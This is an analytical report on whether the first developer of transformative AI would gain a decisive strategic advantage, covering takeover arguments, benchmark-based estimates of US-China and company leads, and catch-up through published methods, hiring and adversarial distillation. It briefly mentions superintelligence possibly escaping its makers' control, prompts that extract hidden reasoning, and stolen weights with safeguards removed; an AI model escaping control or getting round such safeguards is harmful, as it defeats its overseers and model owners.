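# Whether the first developer of transformative AI would gain a decisive advantage

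## The claim that the first developer wins, and what it requires

Many people claim that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, in markets or in world affairs. A good deal of policy rests on this claim. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes a race for global dominance and makes winning it the main goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version of the claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the claim is true, coming second could be a disaster, and a government or company might accept a lot of danger to come first, but much of the hurry achieves very little if the claim is false.

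### What the terms mean

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016 and found that most readers imagined something much smaller. To correct them, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world wars.

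*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability. It usually means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while Rendall and colleagues compare AGI with the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* is well beyond either standard. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A developer could be the first to build AGI without being the first to transform an economy with it, if a rival had more data centres and deployed its own systems faster.

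The largest advantage a first developer might gain is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA). The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, but it concerns only ability. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to attempt domination, or might attempt it and fail through bad luck.

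Historical examples are hard to interpret. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the Spanish victories. Bostrom's phrase "and other advantages" allows for both explanations, so the example gives little idea of how much technology alone would have to contribute.

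### Who has made the claim

Bostrom argued that a very fast jump in capability could give one AI project a decisive advantage. In Grace's discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed, especially if the jump took the rest of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could pull far enough ahead to gain such an advantage even if progress were continuous, like an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster.

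For years, only specialists debated this claim. Politicians and executives talked about an AI race, but they often meant economic competition or didn't make clear what they meant. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the prominence of the claim that the first developer wins to 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, which argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that an alliance of democracies must build it first. He draws on the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years might matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He also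 wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI went from roughly human to far superhuman ability within months.

Later that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI, and a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Technology companies had their own reasons to talk of a race with China, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes them doing so in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also invoked the race in an essay against AI safety regulation.

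People can believe that the first developer would win and still oppose a race to be first. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with sole possession of superintelligence could win a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. But they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close, so they advise against the attempt.

Anthropic made a commercial version of this claim in a pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). The laboratories' leaderboard rankings were still changing month by month when Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026, which is some early evidence against the prediction.

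Arbel and Tokson themselves expect leads in AI to fade, as leads in most earlier technologies did, because knowledge leaks, competitors copy what works, and there is no finish line at which one developer wins. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about electricity in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison got rich, but the overall balance of power stayed the same, and today every developed country has electric light. However, Alexander says explicitly that his argument assumes AI is no more important than electricity or cars. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom reject that assumption, so the comparison doesn't refute their view.

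### Three prizes and three possible winners

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different ideas of what the first developer would win. The most modest is commercial profit. A company could earn enormous sums from AI, as Edison did from electricity, without changing the relative power of nations.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes economic dominance as the result of a lead that reinforces itself. Better AI spreads through the leader's economy, and wider use brings in experience and money, which the leader uses to develop still better AI and buy more hardware. Eventually the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The study classes an outcome as extreme when the income gap between the two economies reaches a hundredfold.

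Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance, and only this level comes close to what Bostrom meant.

A developer could win one of these prizes without the others. *Situational Awareness* suggests that the first superintelligences, even before they were widely deployed, might shut down rival militaries by hacking, so military dominance would come before any economic boom. Sytsma's compounding economy, by contrast, needs no new weapon, and the country that had it might not want to dominate anyone.

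It also matters whether the supposed winner is a company, a country or a bloc of allied countries. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese company. The United States then has a twelve-month lead, provided its government can use what American companies build, but the company itself leads by only three months. A bloc's lead also requires its members to share the technology with one another and keep it from everyone else. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hope a bloc of democracies will win. Sytsma's model has two competing blocs, though it works equally well for single countries.

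Christiano has long thought the claim far more plausible for major nations than for companies. One estimate in Grace's discussion was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. (A developer with a hundred times the budget would need a hundredth of the multiple.) He also thought that a state was more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to start seizing other people's. Kokotajlo responds in his review that a company could use AI to take over the US government from within, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than go to war with it. Whether a company could win therefore depends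 partly on how easily a small group can capture a large institution, which a comparison of budgets does little to show.

### Lead time and capability gap

People measure a lead in two ways, and one can grow while the other shrinks. *Lead time* is how long the follower needs to match what the leader's AI can do now. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same moment.

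Take an invented scale of AI ability. Both developers double their score every year, and the follower is exactly one year behind.

| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 | 10 points | 12 months |
| After one year | 40 | 20 | 20 points | 12 months |
| After two years | 80 | 40 | 40 points | 12 months |
| After three years | 160 | 80 | 80 points | 12 months |

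The gap has grown eightfold, but the follower is no further behind in time. Suppose the follower instead always stays 10 points behind. While both developers gain 10 points a year, the lead time is twelve months. If both speed up to 40 points a year, the follower covers the same 10-point gap in three months.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a lead of 30 years would probably have been enough for world domination in the industrial age, so a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. But he had overlooked, as he explains in his review, that leads measured in time shrink automatically when everyone speeds up.

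He compares the developers to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This represents the case in which each developer keeps all its discoveries to itself. He then supposes that 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, which represents published ideas that anyone can use. In that case, the distance grows a little and the time between them shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument had failed, though he still thought a decisive advantage was possible if a single company did enough of the research, perhaps 30 per cent of what mattered strategically.

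When a commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he conceded that it might. Both probably matter. The capability gap determines how far the leader's weapons or products outclass the follower's, and the lead time determines how long the leader has to build and use them before the follower catches up. A huge gap that lasts six weeks is of little use to a country that needs two years to manufacture drones, but it could be very useful to one that can act through software alone.

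### The conditions the claim needs

For the first developer to end up dominant, five things have to be true:

1. One developer has a clear lead when AI becomes powerful enough to matter.
2. The lead lasts or grows, for instance because AI begins to do the research that improves AI.
3. The lead converts into economic or military power.
4. The holder uses that power, and keeps control of its own AI while doing so.
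5. Rivals fail to stop it.

Advocates of racing focus mostly on getting the lead, and Mateusz finds that they seldom say what the winner should then do, with Amodei a partial exception. Yet a large advantage in power does not easily become control over others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. Mateusz's more extreme case is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This is weaker evidence because, as Mateusz half concedes, industrial countries have had almost nothing to gain there. The leader could also fail to gain control for technical reasons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

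The claim also requires the first developer to be willing to use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but never used them to halt the Soviet programme. Amadori and colleagues treat control of the AI as the assumption that separates people who expect the first developer to rule from people who expect superintelligence to escape its makers and leave nobody in charge.

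Someone can find every step of the argument more likely than not and still think the conclusion improbable. As an invented example, if each of the five conditions is 70 per cent likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each the chance is 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent. A company that only wants profit needs little more than a lead, a lead that lasts and paying customers. At 70 per cent each, the chance of meeting those three conditions is 34 per cent.

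Multiplying the conditions can also understate the chance of a decisive advantage. The later conditions may well be more than 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones hold, because a lead large enough to convert into overwhelming power is also hard to stop. There may also be several ways to win. Sytsma finds that runaway improvement in AI is sufficient for lasting economic dominance but not necessary, because wide deployment and reinvested earnings can also produce that dominance. If a second route had the same 17 per cent chance and were independent of the first, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 31 per cent. But real routes are not independent, since most start from the same lead and face the same rivals. If the economic and military routes differ only at the step where a lead becomes power, and each has a 70 per cent chance there, the chance that at least one succeeds rises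 only from 17 to 22 per cent.

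## How far ahead the leading AI developers have been

Several groups have measured the leads AI developers have had so far, though nobody can yet measure the lead a developer will have when AI becomes transformative. American companies have been ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, usually by four to nine months in recent years. Among the American companies, the leader has changed every few weeks or months.

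### Turning a score gap into months

Most estimates of the lead start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark measures a lead poorly because weak models all score near zero and strong ones eventually all score near 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a technique from educational testing called item response theory. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes the method. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch fits all these numbers together to match the models' actual scores as closely as possible. It can place a model on the scale even if the model has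 taken only some of the tests.

Epoch AI converts scores into time by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time between those two days. Epoch repeats the calculation for every day and takes the average.

On the last day of 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the best Chinese models, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had scored about a point and a half more, so the lag was eight and a half months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 points, so the capability gap was almost nine points. The result is sensitive to small choices. If Epoch had treated scores within two points as equal, Qwen3-Max would have counted as level with o3, and the lag would have been about six months.

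Every model at the top of Epoch's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. By Epoch's method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in that period, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This overlaps with the national comparison, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with a gap of seven points. At one stage, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

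For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. The apparent slight widening since October may reflect a change in method, because the October figure is an average over levels of ability and the May figure is an average over days. The May method also favours open models, since it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

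### Public and private tests

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI uses a simpler version of the same theory, in which a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, or 50 per cent when the two are equal. It gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the scale CAISI derives from this formula, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

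DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they used different tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in other languages, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch thinks makers of open-weight models plausibly do this more. PortBench may also be harder, so the fact that it is private may not explain the whole difference. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek selected the ones it reported.

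The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two Anthropic models from that spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. It also reported that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8.

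### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, and some analysts concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to the model's wins over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

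There was good evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close behind the leading models when it was released. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol seven days earlier. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third, behind those two models, on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 uses that index to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

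However, 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. The Artificial Analysis index was similarly skewed, with 58 per cent of its weight on agentic tasks and short coding problems. From a broader set of tests, scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of two models that OpenAI had released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier.

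Both lags can be right, because they measure different things. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up at coding but was about five months behind overall. The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. In scaling01's extrapolation of the trends, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

A week after Kimi K3 was announced, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well behind the American frontier. The two institutes tested only cyber skills, so their result is weak evidence about general ability, because lags differ between domains. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, but that UK AISI found it closest to a model 4.3 months older on narrow cyber tasks.

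### The gap in the autumn of 2026

By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Even so, some reports described the gap as closing. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These percentages are a poor guide to the gap in time. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 5 per cent apart on the ECI, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

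By the end of November, reports instead suggested that Chinese developers were falling behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. In early December, the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, asked why American models had pulled ahead again. At that time, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

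That is a shortfall of 28 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent China Daily reported two months earlier. Some of the change came from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October to include more realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks and unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁 thinks the revision exposed a gap that the older tests had hidden, which fits what CAISI found with PortBench. If so, part of the apparent widening was a gap that already existed, but the index can't show how much.

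### Looking back and looking forward

Lead time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, whereas most of the lags above measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two are equal if the follower covers the same ground as quickly as the leader did, but lead time is longer if the follower is slower. Analysts can calculate the lag now, but they can only forecast lead time until the follower reaches that level.

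For older models, the follower has arrived. Epoch's scores, together with scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3, show roughly how long Chinese developers took to match four American models that each led the index:

| American model | Released | Chinese model that matched it | Released | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
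| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8 months at most |

These times have been much steadier than the headlines suggest. They are also longer than the about five months by which Kimi K3 trailed the frontier on the day it was announced. A backward-looking lag is shortest when the follower has just released a model, and it then grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better one. Measuring the lag on launch day therefore makes the follower look closer to the frontier than it usually is.

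The available forecast lags are similar to this record or somewhat longer. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the general public. Its ECI score is 161 by scaling01's estimate. Moonshot would reach that score 8.6 months after the launch on its own trend, or 11 months after on the slower trend for the Chinese frontier as a whole. Both forecasts date from July and assume that the trends hold.

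### Models that outsiders cannot test

These measurements depend on which models companies choose to release. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview. The best public model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. GPT-5.5 Pro came within two points of Mythos Preview's estimated score in late April, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, reached that score in June. Anthropic may therefore have been two to three and a half months ahead of any public model. However, the February version may not have been as good as the later one, and OpenAI and Google presumably had unreleased models too.

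Even public models can be hard to measure. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safety system redirected about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and outside evaluators couldn't test the more capable Mythos 5.

Comparisons between countries probably understate the American lead because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this, and suggested that longer safety testing in the United States might add another month to the true lag.

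### Leads between the top companies

OpenAI led the index from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's scores then show first place passing back and forth:

| New leader | Date | Score | Points ahead of the previous leader | Time before another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | about 3 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 0.7 | 10 weeks |
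| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 0.7 | 14 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 1.1 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 161 | 1 | under 5 months |

ProPakistani notes that Anthropic had last led in June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2. The lead changed hands at least seven times in less than a year.

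Most of these changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.2 Pro ran from 150 to 163. Two or three companies are better described as roughly level, with the newest model usually scoring highest. The leader also depended on the kind of work. In September, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found OpenAI's model stronger at operating desktop software and Anthropic's stronger at long tasks that use many tools.

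Claude Fable 5.2 had a larger lead, with a record score of 174 in Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen at about 13 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026, so five points equals more than four months of progress at that pace. By 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in about a week, so it must have had the new model nearly ready. When rivals are all working on their next models, a lead in public scores can greatly overstate the lead in time.

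First place among Chinese developers has been just as unstable. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek had overtaken it by April 2026, Z.ai was probably ahead by June, and Moonshot led again in July. Not every American company stayed ahead of China, either. In July, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, but by December Google shared second place.

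The American lead over China has lasted much longer than any company's lead, but it hasn't grown steadily either. It fluctuated as it shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to roughly five when Kimi K3 appeared, and then seems to have widened in the autumn. Among companies, Anthropic's lead looked the most likely to grow. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's best score was rising by 25 points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), against 14 for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic's lead would have kept growing, but OpenAI's best score rose by nine points between April and the autumn, well above its earlier pace.

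## How followers catch up, and what can stop them

Chinese developers have usually stayed within a year of the American frontier, with far less computing power (*compute*). In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower can manage on a smaller budget because it can borrow from the leader's work instead of repeating all of it. But borrowing narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If the same technique halves costs for both, a leader with ten times as much compute keeps that advantage.

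### Published methods and proof that something works

When a method is published, followers don't have to search for it themselves. This can save them a lot of compute, since AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs. But followers still have to get the method working, and followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final runs. They then have to train a new model, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead.

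Publication helps the leader too. Anyone can use the methods DeepSeek publishes, and big laboratories still follow the academic literature. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that by July 2026, prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Some methods favour whoever has more compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a larger share of compute as training runs get larger.

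A follower can learn something even when the leader publishes very little. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers. Within months, several other laboratories released their own reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

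Rivals learned from the announcement which direction was worth funding. Suppose a laboratory has five equally promising ideas and enough money to test them all. If it learns which one works, it can use the money meant for the other four to improve that one. A leader can prevent this only by keeping secret that the idea works, which is hard to do while selling a product based on it.

### Staff who change employers

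Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Some have gone from OpenAI to smaller companies like Mistral AI, in France. But the leaders can outbid most followers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

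So hiring may currently widen the gap between the two countries, but it probably narrows the gaps between American companies, because they can all afford to poach one another's staff.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects its answers and trains another model (the student) on them. The technique is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from distillation that the teacher's owner forbids. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

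*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes several ways a teacher model can help train a student. The teacher can write new training problems and solutions, spell out its reasoning step by step, or remove errors from existing data. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Checking a sum is easy, but checking that a large program still works after translation into another programming language requires a very capable grader.

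In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. All these figures come from Anthropic. Earlier, in 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large volumes of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security.

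The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 followed Fable 5 so soon that those outputs could probably have shaped only the last stages of its training.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai questions the purpose of the charge, arguing that Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite American companies and agencies behind one agenda. Alibaba has denied a separate accusation about the supply of chips. Other Chinese researchers come closer to conceding the distillation charge. Wang Xiang, also at Fudan, said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS reads as an admission that they depend on distillation.

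### Why distillation is hard to block

Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, though a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes extract it. These developers also look for suspicious accounts and traffic. But one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks immediately replace any account a company closes. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

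Customers can also use the same model through a cloud provider. Amazon's cloud service promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models, so Anthropic may see little of how its model is used there. Stricter checks can also make products harder to access, and Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies must weigh ease of access against preventing misuse.

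The US government has begun to help companies counter distillation. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum that described "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns and promised companies support. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Officials have threatened sanctions, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) that technology could also address the problem. Anthropic published material on its distillation defences in October and OpenAI in November, according to a reading list on radio.dk.

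Even a complete block on distilling from Claude or GPT would come late, because once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability and released an open model, others can distil from that model instead. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to be teachers, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

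Nobody has directly measured how much distilled data improves Chinese models. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and CNAS puts the cost of the training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Public models offer some guidance. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with these scores on two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

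| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on AIME and GPQA. Estimates of the compute saved also vary, from several-fold for GPQA to at least a hundredfold for MATH, so judging by MATH alone would greatly overrate distillation. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. From such cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation saves several-fold in compute across a broad range of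 skills, but less than tenfold. It adds that a developer probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well.

Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). CNAS reasons that even a third of the larger figure would far exceed the roughly 6.4 billion tokens on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. But the three companies didn't take equal shares, and Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with about 13 million to MiniMax. At Lambert's estimated number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek got between 1.4 and 3.8 billion. That could still be useful, since developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens. Unless a lot of traffic went undetected, though, these exchanges are a weak explanation for DeepSeek's progress and a better one for MiniMax's.

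Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be another sign of distillation. In cyber tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32 per cent at developing software exploits, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about them from Claude's outputs. This fits distillation, but the company could also have put its limited resources into coding and office work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on narrow cyber tasks than it was overall, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

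People who know this evidence still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. 祁 gives most of the credit to better algorithms and efficient engineering. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Epoch's guess of a several-fold saving is probably the best available. A saving that large is a great help to a company short of chips, but it still leaves plenty for its own engineers to do.

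### Stolen weights and falling costs

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as files. A thief who copies them gets the whole model at once, whereas distillation passes on only what appears in the model's answers. The thief can also remove the safeguards and retrain the model.

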